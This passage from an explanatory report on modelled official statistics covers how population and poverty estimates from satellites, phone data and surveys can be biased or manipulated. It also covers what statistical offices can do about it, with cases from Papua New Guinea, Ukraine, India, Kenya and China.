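The date on the estimate is also a choice. The head counts come from 2019 to 2021, and the satellite images from July 2021 to January 2022. WorldPop says the result cannot be assigned to one precise date, while the statistical office presents it as the population in 2021. At 3% growth a year, moving the date by one year is equivalent to changing the estimate by about 350,000 people. The model also leaves out migration, for lack of data.

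The published 95% interval, from 11.64 to 12.03 million, is only about 3% wide and reflects few of these choices. Nnanatu and colleagues passed only the average building prediction from the first step to the second, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the number of buildings. WorldPop warned in its release that systematic biases most likely remained. The PNG National Statistical Office's public booklet, *National Population Estimate 2021*, says that accuracy varies between the national and local levels and that the estimate does not replace a census. The booklet gives the national total to the last person, without an interval.

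### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a modeller wants to use four surveyed villages in a province to estimate the population of the province's other villages, where satellite images show 500 buildings in open country. All the numbers here are invented.

| Village | People counted | Buildings detected | People per detected building |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| B | 240 | 60 | 4 |
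| C | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| D (forest) | 200 | 10 | 20 |

Village D really has 50 buildings, but trees hide 40 of them. Village B had two counts, 300 from a net campaign and 180 from a town listing, and the table uses their average. The modeller could now calculate the missing population in several ways:

| Choice | People per building | Estimate for the 500 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Average the four villages' densities | 8 | 4,000 |
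| Divide all the people by all detected buildings | 5 | 2,500 |
| Correct village D to 50 buildings, then divide | 4 | 2,000 |
| As above, but use the net campaign's count for B | 4.3 | 2,150 |
| As above, but use the town listing's count for B | 3.7 | 1,850 |

A careful reviewer would reject the first method, because one odd village doubles the result. The others are easier to defend, especially if nobody knows how many buildings the trees hide, but their estimates still range from 1,850 to 2,500. An official who wanted a low number would only have to argue for the correction and the town listing. Both arguments would sound reasonable, and every head count in the calculation would be genuine. Aragão and Linsi describe this kind of opportunistic choice of method.

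### How accurate population grids are

Modellers often publish population estimates as a grid of small squares, with a number of people for each. Unlike the model for Papua New Guinea, most well-known global grids are top-down, meaning they use satellite data to spread each district's census total over the squares. A top-down grid can therefore have the right total for a district and still put people in the wrong places.

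Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five such grids against resettlement counts from dam projects. When a dam floods a valley, the authorities usually count the people who have to move. The researchers found 307 dams in 35 countries with both a published resettlement count and a mapped reservoir. They laid the outline of each reservoir over population maps from five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside. Because the outlines tended to be smaller than the full reservoirs, the researchers multiplied the results by 1.23.

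Every grid showed far fewer people than the dam authorities had reported. The shortfall ranged from 53% for WorldPop's grid to 84% for GHS-POP, from the European Commission's research centre. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% for maps of 2000 to 32% for maps of 2010, the last year with usable dam records. The researchers suggested that censuses might miss many rural people, and some newspapers reported that the world could have billions more people than estimated.

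Two groups of researchers disputed this. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Billions uncounted?* that people can leave a valley long before the dam is finished. The Brombachsee reservoir project in Germany took almost 30 years, and the authorities bought the settlements soon after it began, so a map from ten years before completion would correctly show an empty valley. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated their analysis with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion, which supported their result, but even those maps are too late for a project like the Brombachsee.

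Koebe and colleagues also noted that 203 of the 307 dams were in China. Leaving China out hardly changed the overall result, but it cut the shortfall of one grid, GRUMP, from 67% to 12% and raised WorldPop's from 53% to 71%. The study had recommended WorldPop's grid as the least biased, and that advice depends heavily on the Chinese dams.

The second reply came from people who make the grids and so have an interest in the outcome. Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets*, argue that most of the people are misplaced rather than missing. The grids use the present locations of lakes and rivers for every year and can't show buildings that a reservoir has since covered, so a map of an earlier year may place a flooded village's inhabitants on the new shore. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*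 reports that the differences between the datasets largely disappear if the analysis includes the land within five kilometres of the reservoirs. Uhl and colleagues estimate that such misplacement affects less than 2% of the world's rural population.

The replies are convincing about the global total. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had written that their dams were not a statistically representative sample. They later added a note to Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, saying that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. But misplacement matters for anyone who uses the figures for the grid's small squares. If a grid places a village five kilometres from its true location, the inhabitants can be counted in the next district, and the money for their clinic can go there too.

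*How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* describes a test on a simulated population for Khomas, the region around Namibia's capital. The accuracy of individual grid squares differed so much between town and countryside that figures for a single neighbourhood would probably be wrong. Outdated census data made surprisingly little difference. The test covered only one simulated region and one grid, but it suggests that a new census would not necessarily correct the errors in individual squares.

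The best evidence on bottom-up models comes from Zambia, where a 2022 census followed a modelled estimate for 2019. Tatem and colleagues, several of whom built such models, report a correlation above 0.95 between the two across wards and districts. The model ranked places well, but its estimates tended to be higher than the census counts. The excess shrank considerably when the comparison included only places where the census had found homes, so the model had probably assigned residents to some shops, schools or warehouses. The difference in Papua New Guinea is in the same direction, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

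### Ukraine's count from phone data

On 23 January 2020 a Ukrainian minister, Dmytro Dubilet, announced that 37.3 million people lived in the country. Ukraine's last census, in 2001, had found more than 48 million. The news outlet Hromadske reports that the new calculation took three months and, according to the minister, cost nothing extra. Nobody had gone door to door, but Hromadske's headline called the result the first census in more than 15 years.

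EMPR's *Ukraine Population Estimated at 37.3 Million, Government Reports* says that the government used three methods and that Dubilet put the difference between their results at 2.86%. One method combined data from mobile phone operators with opinion polls and official registers.

A population estimate based on phone data depends on the assumed number of SIM cards per person, because operators count cards, and some adults have two while small children have none. In an invented example, 44 million active cards would mean 40 million people at 1.1 cards per person, but 36.7 million at 1.2. A poll about phone use might not be precise enough to show which ratio is right.

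The definition of the population also mattered. The estimate covered people physically in Ukraine on 1 December 2019, leaving out everyone abroad, in Crimea, and in the parts of the Donbas outside government control. Comparing its 37 million with the 48 million of 2001 would therefore greatly overstate the decline. Comparing three methods won't reveal this problem if all three leave out the same people.

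Papua New Guinea's government had reason to dislike a high figure, but it is harder to say which figure Ukraine's government would have preferred. Ukraine's procedure was weak because a cabinet member presented the result and vouched that the methods agreed, so the public had to trust a politician about choices that statisticians should make.

### What to record about any model

An office can write down the following choices for every modelled figure it publishes. The third column gives examples of alternatives worth testing.

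| Choice | What to record | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Who counts as a resident, as poor or as employed, and on what date | Include people temporarily abroad, or use another poverty line |
| Ground truth | Who collected it, why, and what respondents could gain from their answers | Leave out one source at a time |
| Exclusions | How many records dropped out, and for what reason | Restore those that staff can match by hand |
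| Conflicts | What happened where two sources disagreed | Use the newer source, or the higher and lower values in turn |
| Main input | The supplier, version and date of the building map or phone data, and who may see them | Use a rival map or another operator |
| Known gaps | What the input misses, and how the model corrects for it | Apply no correction, or a stronger one |
| Covariates | Every candidate, and the rule for keeping or dropping it | Use another selection rule |
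| Formula | The type of model, its settings, and how it borrows from neighbouring areas | Use a simpler model, or a different type |
| Manual changes | Any result that a person altered after the model had run, with the reason | Publish the unaltered result beside it |
| Discarded versions | Each version's results, who rejected it, when and why | Compare them all with the published figure |

The last row would have helped most in Papua New Guinea. A dated list of the estimate's versions, with the total from each, could have shown whether the fall from 17 million resulted from a correction to the building data, a switch to different data or a meeting with officials. The list is most useful if the office settles its choices before it sees any results.

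### Measuring the effect of each choice

Once the choices are written down, the office can rerun the model with alternatives to measure how much each one changes the estimate. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Bourke and Allen's three growth rates are a simple example.

The analysts begin with a baseline, usually the version they intend to publish. They change one choice, leave everything else alone, rerun the whole model and note the difference. In the invented province above, the baseline is 2,000 people. Removing the correction for trees adds 500, and switching to the net campaign's count for village B adds 150, so the office should focus on finding out how many buildings the trees hide.

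Changing one choice at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Using the net campaign's count adds about 150 people with the correction for trees and about 188 without it, because the same extra residents are divided among fewer buildings. The analysts should also vary several choices together. Eight choices with two options each give 256 versions, and a computer can often run them all. Twelve choices with three options each give more than half a million, so the analysts can instead run a few hundred chosen at random, which will show the range well enough.

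Analysts should record local results as well as the national total. A new building map might move 200,000 people from one province to another without changing the total, and this could shift a parliamentary seat or a grant. The study of dams shows how an average can hide such changes. Leaving out China barely altered the overall result but reversed the order of two grids. For poverty figures, the analysts can count how many districts cross the threshold for aid in each version.

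The office can then publish the range of results next to the ordinary uncertainty interval. If the interval runs from 11.6 to 12.0 million but reasonable versions of the model give estimates from 9 to 13 million, readers should know about the wider range. They can also see where the published estimate falls within it. If only five of 200 versions give a lower poverty rate than the published one, the office should be able to explain its choice without referring to the result. This pattern doesn't prove manipulation, because the published version may be the best of them.

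The office could also abuse the analysis by testing only alternatives that hardly differ from the baseline, which would make a fragile estimate look solid. Critics and outside statisticians should be able to propose some of the alternatives, and the office should explain any refusal to run them in writing. The range should exclude versions that clearly fail against ground truth, because otherwise an official could use an absurdly high estimate to make a convenient one look moderate.

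Rerunning a model cannot reveal an error that all its versions share. If households in Papua New Guinea exaggerated their size to get more mosquito nets, every version fitted to those counts will produce an estimate that is too high, whichever map or formula it uses.

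## Protect the data that go into the model

Rerunning a model with different settings cannot correct false or outdated data, so a statistical office has to protect its data before modelling starts. Most modelled estimates depend on surveys, satellite images or phone records. A government usually controls its own surveys and has some power over phone companies because it licenses them, but it rarely controls the satellites.

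### Who pays for the surveys

The easiest way for a government to avoid an unwelcome poverty figure is to leave the survey out of the budget. Nobody has to falsify anything, and outsiders can't easily tell a political decision from a real shortage of money. Many poorer countries also rely on foreign donors for their surveys, so a donor's decision to cut funding can also prevent a survey.

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) show how suddenly this can happen. They ask households about births, deaths, health, schooling and living conditions, and researchers have trained many satellite-based wealth models on them. USAID, the US aid agency, provided most of the money. PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025) reports that the US government terminated the programme on 24 February 2025, after it had supported more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries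 since 1984. According to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, this ended a $236.8 million contract due to run until 2029 and halted more than two dozen surveys under way. The termination was part of a much wider cut in US aid, so it was probably not a reaction to any country's figures. Countries lost a source of training data. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* points out that the surveys, which most countries held about every five years, were also an independent check on official records.

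The programme has partly recovered. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave it a three-year emergency grant to keep its website and data available and finish some surveys. The DHS Program says that other donors and host countries are paying to complete selected surveys, and it announced in January 2026 that new surveys were under way. A panel of data experts who met in May 2026 still saw funding gaps, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*.

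For a time, the termination also restricted access to surveys completed years earlier. King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* reports that new researchers could not register for the data and existing users could not add countries. A statistical office can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the microdata (each household's answers), along with the questionnaires and sampling plan. But the UN Statistics Division cites a 2023 analysis which found that only about a third of low- and lower-middle-income countries managed their own microdata repositories.

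Other sources of money are shrinking too. Development aid from governments fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. Statistical offices in low- and middle-income countries told UN researchers that cuts were already affecting their household surveys. Of the 135 countries carrying out national statistical plans that year, only 59% had full funding for them, and only 15% did in sub-Saharan Africa.

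### Why an old survey weakens a new map

A model learns how poverty and the covariates were related at the time of the survey. Suppose the survey behind the invented formula for village poverty dates from 2018, when only the better-off villages had electricity, and that a government programme has connected most of the poor villages by 2026. A village whose brightness rose from 1 to 2 when it was connected would get a poverty estimate eight points lower, even if its residents earn no more than before.

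The office could label this map "2026" because the satellite images are from 2026, but the model's information about poverty is eight years old. Testing the model on villages held back from the 2018 survey would not reveal the error, because those villages also reflect the 2018 relationship between the images and poverty. A government that electrifies villages and postpones the next survey could therefore get years of falling poverty estimates without anyone changing the model.

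A widening gap between the date of the images and the date of the survey is a warning sign, so the office should publish both dates. It can also set a maximum age for the survey data in advance and stop updating the map once the data are older than that. This gives the finance ministry a reason to pay for the next survey, since there will be no new figures without it. A multi-year budget and more than one funder reduce the risk further. Where a full survey is too expensive, even a small random one, kept as an audit sample, can show how far the relationship between the images and the survey results has changed.

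### Checks on respondents and interviewers

Respondents may change what they report if they think money depends on their answers. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in Indonesia in which researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people underreported their televisions by 16% to look less wealthy.

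Local officials can distort the answers on a larger scale. Colombia used a household questionnaire to calculate a poverty score that determined who could receive social benefits. After local officials learned the formula, manipulation of the scores amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to a study by Camacho and Conover. Suspiciously many households scored just below the cutoff. A statistical office can look for such clusters in its own data wherever a threshold decides who gets money. A model trained on manipulated answers will learn the distortion and apply it to places where nobody cheated.

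Interviewers sometimes invent interviews too, either to save themselves a long walk or because somebody has told them what to find. Several inexpensive checks make this harder:

- The interviewer's tablet records the time and position of every interview, so a supervisor can notice ten interviews from one café in an hour.
- A separate team returns to a random share of the households and repeats a few questions that should have the same answers, such as the number of rooms.
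- Analysts compare interviewers who worked in the same area and look into any whose households are unusually alike.
- The office sends interviewers to districts where they don't depend on the local officials for their next job.
- The database keeps every original answer and logs who changed it, when and why.

Such checks can fail once a government replaces the person in charge, as happened with Argentina's price index. Someone outside the survey team should therefore also receive a copy of the original data.

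### Satellite images and the burning of Indian fields

NASA and other space agencies give away many of their satellite images, while companies such as Planet sell licences to theirs. Few governments could alter these images. The greater risks are that a supplier withdraws access or changes its product, and that people on the ground change what the satellites can detect.

Farmers in northern India appear to have timed their fires to avoid being counted by satellites. After the rice harvest, many of them burn the stubble left in the fields, and the smoke adds to the haze over Delhi. Officials have used satellite counts of these fires to judge whether Punjab and Haryana, the two main states involved, are bringing the practice under control. The counts come from polar-orbiting satellites, which pass over each place at about the same times every day. NASA's *New Timing for Stubble Burning in India*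 explains that farmers used to light most fires between 1 and 2 p.m., when one of these satellites passes, but now light most of them between 4 and 6 p.m., so the satellites miss many.

Geostationary satellites revealed the change because each stays above one point on the equator and can watch the same region all day. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist based at a NASA centre, used a South Korean one that collects data every ten minutes. Its images from 1 November 2024 show few or no fires at 1:30 p.m. and several at 4:20 p.m., according to Health Policy Watch's *Delhi Air Pollution*. Scientists at India's space agency found the same pattern in data from the European Meteosat satellites, where the peak in fires moved from about 1:30 p.m. in 2020 to about 5 p.m. in 2024.

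Meanwhile, the official counts suggested great progress. Outlook India's *Stubble Burning* reports that in 2024 the government's commission on air quality praised Punjab for cutting the number of fires by nearly 71% in a year, while Jethva told the broadcaster NDTV that it was "not true" that fires had gone down. According to another NDTV report, which NASA cites, the central government told parliament in December 2025 that burning in the two states was down by 90%. Jethva counted more fires in 2025 than in 2024, though fewer than in 2021, 2022 or 2023. Outlook Business' *Farmers in Punjab & Haryana Shift Stubble Fires to Evenings* also reports a significant decline in the area burnt. Farmers probably burn less than they did a few years ago, but the official counts exaggerate the improvement.

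The Indian space agency's scientists concluded that farmers had started burning later in the day to avoid detection, which is plausible because the authorities punish burning. Officials may have encouraged them. In November 2024 India's Supreme Court took up a newspaper report alleging that local officials in Punjab were advising farmers to burn after 4 p.m. We cannot tell from the times of the fires whose idea it was, but a state government that is criticized for every fire in the satellite count has little reason to discourage the delay.

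The remedy is to combine sources with different weaknesses. Geostationary satellites catch the evening fires but can miss small ones, because they are much farther from the Earth and their images are less detailed. The space agency's scientists therefore recommended using both kinds of satellite, ThePrint reports. According to NDTV, the Indian research group iFOREST also wants the government to map burnt land. A burnt field stays dark after the fire goes out, so farmers gain much less by timing their fires to avoid the satellites.

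### Night-time light and elections

Night-time light has a similar weakness, because governments influence who has electricity and when. *Election cycles and electricity provision* (Baskaran, Min and Uppal, 2015) examined special elections in Indian states. These are held when a seat falls vacant, so the government has little control over the timing. Satellite images showed that constituencies became brighter around these elections, which the paper attributes to state governments sending them more power. The effect was stronger where the seat was closely contested or the government had only a small majority.

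These governments wanted votes and probably weren't thinking about poverty maps. A model that estimates wealth from brightness would still have shown the constituencies getting richer just before they voted. An office can limit this error by averaging light over a whole year, which reduces the effect of a few weeks of extra power. It can also check whether estimated wealth rises mainly in places that are about to vote, and whether slower-changing covariates, such as roof size and material, also indicate a rise.

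Archiving the images lets others repeat these checks later. Suppliers reprocess old images and replace old versions of their building maps, so a link to the supplier's website is not enough. The office should store the files it used and publish a hash of each one (a short code, calculated from the file's contents, that changes if anyone alters the file). If the licence restricts access, as it did for Papua New Guinea's building map, the contract should at least let an outside reviewer examine the files.

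### Access to phone records

Phone companies collect call detail records for billing and can stop sharing them at any time. A company might want more money, fear a privacy scandal or change owners. A government could also hint to a company whose licence is up for renewal that it should stop sharing data. If the statistics office has meanwhile dropped the survey that the phone data replaced, it has no other source to use.

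A contract can reduce this risk by specifying what the data contain, what period they cover and how much notice a company must give before it stops supplying them. A legal right of access is stronger, because the office doesn't have to renegotiate it every few years. The European Union amended its regulation on European statistics in 2024 to let statistical offices require data from private companies under certain conditions. The right should belong to the statistical office alone. If a ministry can ask for the same records, people may reasonably fear surveillance, and the ministry gains a way to decide what the statisticians receive.

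To protect privacy, operators often process the records on their own computers and hand over only totals, such as the number of phones in each district, so the office cannot check the individual records. The office can write the processing code itself, ask an independent auditor to watch it run, and have the operator deposit a hash of each day's file. The hash would reveal any later change to the file, but not whether the file was false from the beginning.

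Using data from several phone operators also helps. If the number of active phones in a province falls by a fifth at one company and stays level at its competitors, customers have probably switched or the company has changed its records. A sudden jump on the day a new tariff or SIM registration rule takes effect is unlikely to reflect people actually moving.

### What it costs to fool a model

People can also change how they use their phones. Lenders in Kenya already feed phone data into a model to decide on small loans, and borrowers have tried to work out which behavior helps them get a loan. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes this case and an experiment that measured how easily people can game such a model.

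The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not the content of their calls or messages. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a random reward for changing one habit, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each habit was to change. Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner. Only some of them saw the formula that determined the payment.

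The researchers assumed that sending *d* more texts a week than usual costs a person ½*cd*² cents in effort, where *c* measures how hard the habit is to change. At a reward of *β* cents per text, people gain most by sending *β/c* extra texts. For texts, *c* was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent should produce about 29 more texts a week. For outgoing calls, *c* was 0.48, so the same reward should produce only two more calls.

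An ordinary model ignores this response. It chooses the weights that best predict income from people's normal behaviour, *x*. The researchers instead chose the weights that would predict best after people had reacted to them. With one habit, this means finding the α and β that minimise the average of:

**(true value − α − β × (x + β/c))²**

The term *β/c* is the amount of gaming that the weight will cause. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as people at the 10th, so it raises some scores more than others, and the researchers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. A high score could therefore come from a high income or from a talent for gaming, and a large weight on an easily changed habit makes the two harder to tell apart.

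For income, the two methods gave these weights, in US cents per action:

| Habit | Difficulty of changing it (*c*) | Ordinary weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 p.m. | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The adjusted method kept most of the weight on calls and removed almost three quarters of the weight on texts sent. Across all the characteristics tested, the ordinary model's typical error was $3.78 when participants did not know the formula and $4.64 when they did, an increase of 23%. When participants knew the adjusted model's formula, its typical error was $4.13, which is 9.3% higher than the ordinary model's error when its formula was secret.

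These results support the method more than they support estimating income from phones. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the adjusted weights' advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The adjusted model is also slightly less accurate when nobody tries to game it.

The common alternatives have drawbacks too. A secret formula can leak, and an official statistic needs a public method anyway. Leaving out every input that people can easily change discards useful information. Many companies retrain their models after people adapt, but in simulations with the Kenyan data, retraining stopped helping after about four rounds and then made the predictions worse.

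A statistical office can apply the same reasoning to a poverty map, although the people with a motive to manipulate the data would more often be mayors and ministers than phone users. In the invented village formula, one more unit of brightness lowers the estimate as much as a paved road eight kilometres closer, but street lamps cost far less than eight kilometres of road. If aid or praise depends on the estimates, brightness should therefore have a smaller weight than its accuracy alone would justify. The office could rarely run an experiment to measure these costs, but it could ask engineers and local staff to estimate them. In the Kenyan study, 171 people's guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Even so, weights based on the guesses considerably improved the simulated results for income, though they made almost no difference for intelligence, the other characteristic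 tested this way.

### Does automation remove human interference?

Automatic measurement leaves fewer people able to change a number, and some governments have adopted it for that reason. China's air pollution monitors provide the best evidence on how well this works, because researchers can compare the figures reported before and after automation.

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and the central government judged them by their number of "blue sky days". Researchers found suspiciously many days that barely qualified. The government later built about 1,500 automatic stations that sent their readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared each city's readings just before and just after its monitors became automatic. The switch gave no reason to expect a jump in actual pollution, but reported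 concentrations of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low. The underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

Local officials then tampered with the monitoring equipment, which their own environmental bureaus still operated. In late 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, but the tampering continued. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a set of slides by Yang (2026), describes a 2018 case in Linfen, where people blocked the air inlets, sprayed water on the sensors and switched the monitors off and on at night. This lowered the readings by 30–50%. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the firm that ran the stations.

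Cities could also win over the firms legally, by giving them contracts. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, a firm's probability of winning contracts from the cities whose air it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed such a contract, its reported level of PM2.5, an even finer kind of particle, fell by about 6%, while satellite estimates of the same pollutant did not change. Polluters near the stations also became 44% less likely to receive a penalty for air pollution than those farther away.

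There may be innocent explanations for part of this. Yang, who discussed the study at a conference, pointed out that a city might hire the firm because it already works there. Fisman and colleagues counter this by comparing these cities with others that hired one of the six firms at the same time, but not the one monitoring them. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that polluters moved a short distance away from a station, because the satellite estimates cover a radius of ten kilometres and could miss the real improvement there. Still, the timing of the fall and the drop in penalties make collusion the more likely explanation.

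Automation in China therefore reduced interference but did not end it. Officials could no longer type in a lower number, and the 6% distortion that Fisman and colleagues found is much smaller than the 35% jump, although the two studies measured different particles. Cheating also became more expensive. Yang notes that a local bureau could once tamper with its own readings for free but later had to award a real contract.

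A statistical office that buys satellite products, phone data or modelling from a company faces a similar risk. The office can require suppliers to disclose their other government contracts, and exclude those that work for a ministry or province whose performance the figures will measure. Where only a few companies can do the work, a strict ban may leave too few bidders, and the office may have to settle for disclosure and a second supplier.

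China has also used satellites to reduce its reliance on local reports in other fields. In its 2016 agricultural census, for example, the National Bureau of Statistics measured crop areas from satellite images. Such systems protect the central government from false reports by cities and provinces that want to look better than they are. They do not prevent the central government from misleading the public for the same reason, because it chooses the operators, receives the data and decides what to publish.

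## Test the estimates before relying on them

A model can estimate poverty badly even if nobody has tampered with its data, and large errors make it easier to choose a convenient estimate. If a model's estimates are usually within two percentage points of the truth, a minister who wants a poverty rate ten points lower has to overrule the statisticians openly. But if they are often wrong by ten points, the minister can ask for another version of the model that gives the lower rate, and nobody can show that it is worse.

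Validation measures these errors, but a model can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. The result depends on what the testers treat as the truth, which places they hold back and how they score the errors.

### What the best-known poverty maps scored

Jean and colleagues (2016) made satellite poverty maps widely known with a study of five African countries. Few villages had survey data, so they first trained a neural network to use daytime images to predict night-time brightness, which is available everywhere. They then predicted wealth in the surveyed villages from the features the network had learned. Yeh and colleagues (2020) trained a network on free Landsat satellite images and night-time light data for about 20,000 African villages. Chi and colleagues (2022) added other sources, such as phone network data, and mapped all low- and middle-income countries.

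*Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) lists R² scores from eight papers, ranging from 0.56 to 0.76. Jean's and Chi's models each score 0.56, Yeh's scores 0.67, and the paper's own model scores 0.75. The studies used different data and tests, so small differences between the scores mean little.

All eight models predict possessions, because the Demographic and Health Surveys they were trained on record what households own. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues use the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them, including a car and a flush toilet. Official poverty rates usually depend on income or consumption, which can fall years before a family gives up its television.

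*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compared an asset index from Sri Lanka's 2012 census with official estimates of consumption poverty for the country's 331 administrative divisions. Only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets. A model that reproduced the asset index perfectly would therefore miss eight of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption. An office that publishes a map based on an asset index should call it a map of wealth or assets, or test it separately against consumption.

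### Why the usual test can mislead

Most researchers test a map by comparing its estimates with survey results for the same small areas, but those results are also uncertain. If half the households in a village are poor and interviewers visit 20 at random, the survey result will typically miss the true rate by about 11 percentage points. Even a perfect map would score badly against such figures, and a worse map could outscore a better one by chance.

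Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025), in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, avoided this problem by treating a very large Mexican survey from 2015 as a complete census, so that they knew the "true" poverty rate of every municipality in it. According to the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, their article on an earlier version of the study, they then drew 500 smaller samples, each standing in for a separate survey, and used each one to estimate poverty by several methods. They could then measure how far each method's estimates were from the known rates.

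The article also points out that a constant error does not affect a correlation. If a ministry added ten percentage points to every district's estimated poverty rate, or subtracted ten, the correlation with the true rates would stay the same. So would R² when researchers calculate it by squaring the correlation, as many do. A map could therefore rank every district correctly and still get the national poverty rate badly wrong.

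Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) found that machine learning could rival traditional poverty mapping if it had good inputs, such as municipal averages from a census, but performed poorly with publicly available geographic data alone. The 2025 version of the study is more critical. It concludes that machine learning does worse than traditional methods, mainly because satellite data predict poverty only weakly. It also finds that, even with the same inputs, machine learning produces more biased estimates, especially for the poorest areas, which is a serious fault in a map meant to direct aid.

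A high score can also measure agreement between two models. Salas (2026) trained one model on census data, and it matched official poverty figures with an R² of about 0.84. A second set of models then used satellite features to predict the first model's estimates, and the best reached 0.68. The 0.68 does not show how well satellite features predict poverty itself, because the estimates used to test the second set of models included any errors the first model had made.

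### More favourable tests against censuses

*How Accurate Is a Poverty Map Based on Remote Sensing Data?* (van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2022) compares two poverty maps of Malawi made from the same 2010/11 household survey. One combined the survey with the 2008 census and the other with satellite data. The maps showed the same broad pattern of poverty but gave markedly different estimates for some areas. The paper concludes that satellite-based maps may be good enough for comparing groups of areas but less reliable for a single small area. The census-based map is also an estimate, so some of the disagreement may come from its errors.

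Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025) ran a larger test in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, using census records from seven countries in Africa and Asia. For each country, they drew 100 simulated surveys from the census, used them with geographic data to train a traditional linear model and three machine learning models, and compared the results with the full census. XGBoost was the most accurate on average. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its estimates of asset wealth had an average correlation of 0.89 with the census, compared with 0.83 for the linear model.

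For two of the countries, Merfeld and colleagues also estimated poverty rates. The results show why an office should report errors in percentage points:

| | Malawi | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| National poverty rate | about 50% | about 21% |
| Correlation between XGBoost estimates and the census-based rates | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Average error of an area's estimate | 14.2 points | 7.3 points |

The correlations are almost the same, but the average error in Malawi is nearly twice as large. With an error of 14 points, a minister could describe the same area as mostly poor or mostly not poor. The errors are also measured against an imperfect benchmark, because neither census recorded consumption and the researchers had to predict it from each household's assets.

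### Why the studies disagree

Corral and colleagues asked whether satellite data can replace a census, while Merfeld and colleagues asked which method best uses geographic data when no recent census is available. XGBoost could be the best method in that situation and still be less accurate than a good census-based map. *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico Using Satellite Imagery* supports both results. Adding satellite data to a household survey improved poverty estimates for Mexican municipalities, but the estimates for 2015 were still less accurate than estimates for 2010 based on a household census.

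The detail of the inputs also differed. The Mexican test described by the World Bank used one value per municipality for each geographic input, which averages a poor village with the prosperous town next to it. Merfeld and colleagues used values for much smaller units, such as 8,763 units for 346 areas in Burkina Faso.

This still leaves a disagreement about machine learning, since Corral and colleagues found it more biased than traditional methods even with the same inputs. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of accuracy measures. Merfeld and colleagues looked mainly at correlations and average errors, and a model can do well on both while consistently underestimating poverty in the poorest places. A government deciding where to send aid should give more weight to the errors in those places than to the average error.

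### Shrinkage makes poor places look less poor

Models underestimate extreme poverty because the usual way of training them rewards guesses near the average. Suppose ten villages look the same from above. Eight have a poverty rate of 50% and two have a rate of 80%. A model that minimises the squared error will predict 56% for all ten, because that is the average rate. It slightly overestimates poverty in eight villages and underestimates it by 24 points in the two poorest.

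This is shrinkage. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe it with a straight line:

**predicted value = k × true value + m + random error**

The model reproduces differences between places at full size when *k* is 1 and shrinks them when *k* is below 1. The researchers trained neural networks on satellite images for about 69,000 African survey sites and found an average *k* of 0.79, although R² was around 0.75. Two neighbourhoods that were 50 points apart on the wealth index would appear only about 40 points apart. The model would also understate the effects of policy, showing a gain of about eight points if an aid programme raised wealth by ten.

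This error benefits a government accused of neglecting a province, even if nobody has interfered with the model, because it makes the province look closer to the national average than it is.

The simpler of the two corrections in the paper reverses the straight line. The analysts take survey sites that they kept out of training, compare the predictions with the survey results, and estimate *k* and *m*. They then calculate:

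**corrected value = (predicted value − m) ÷ k**

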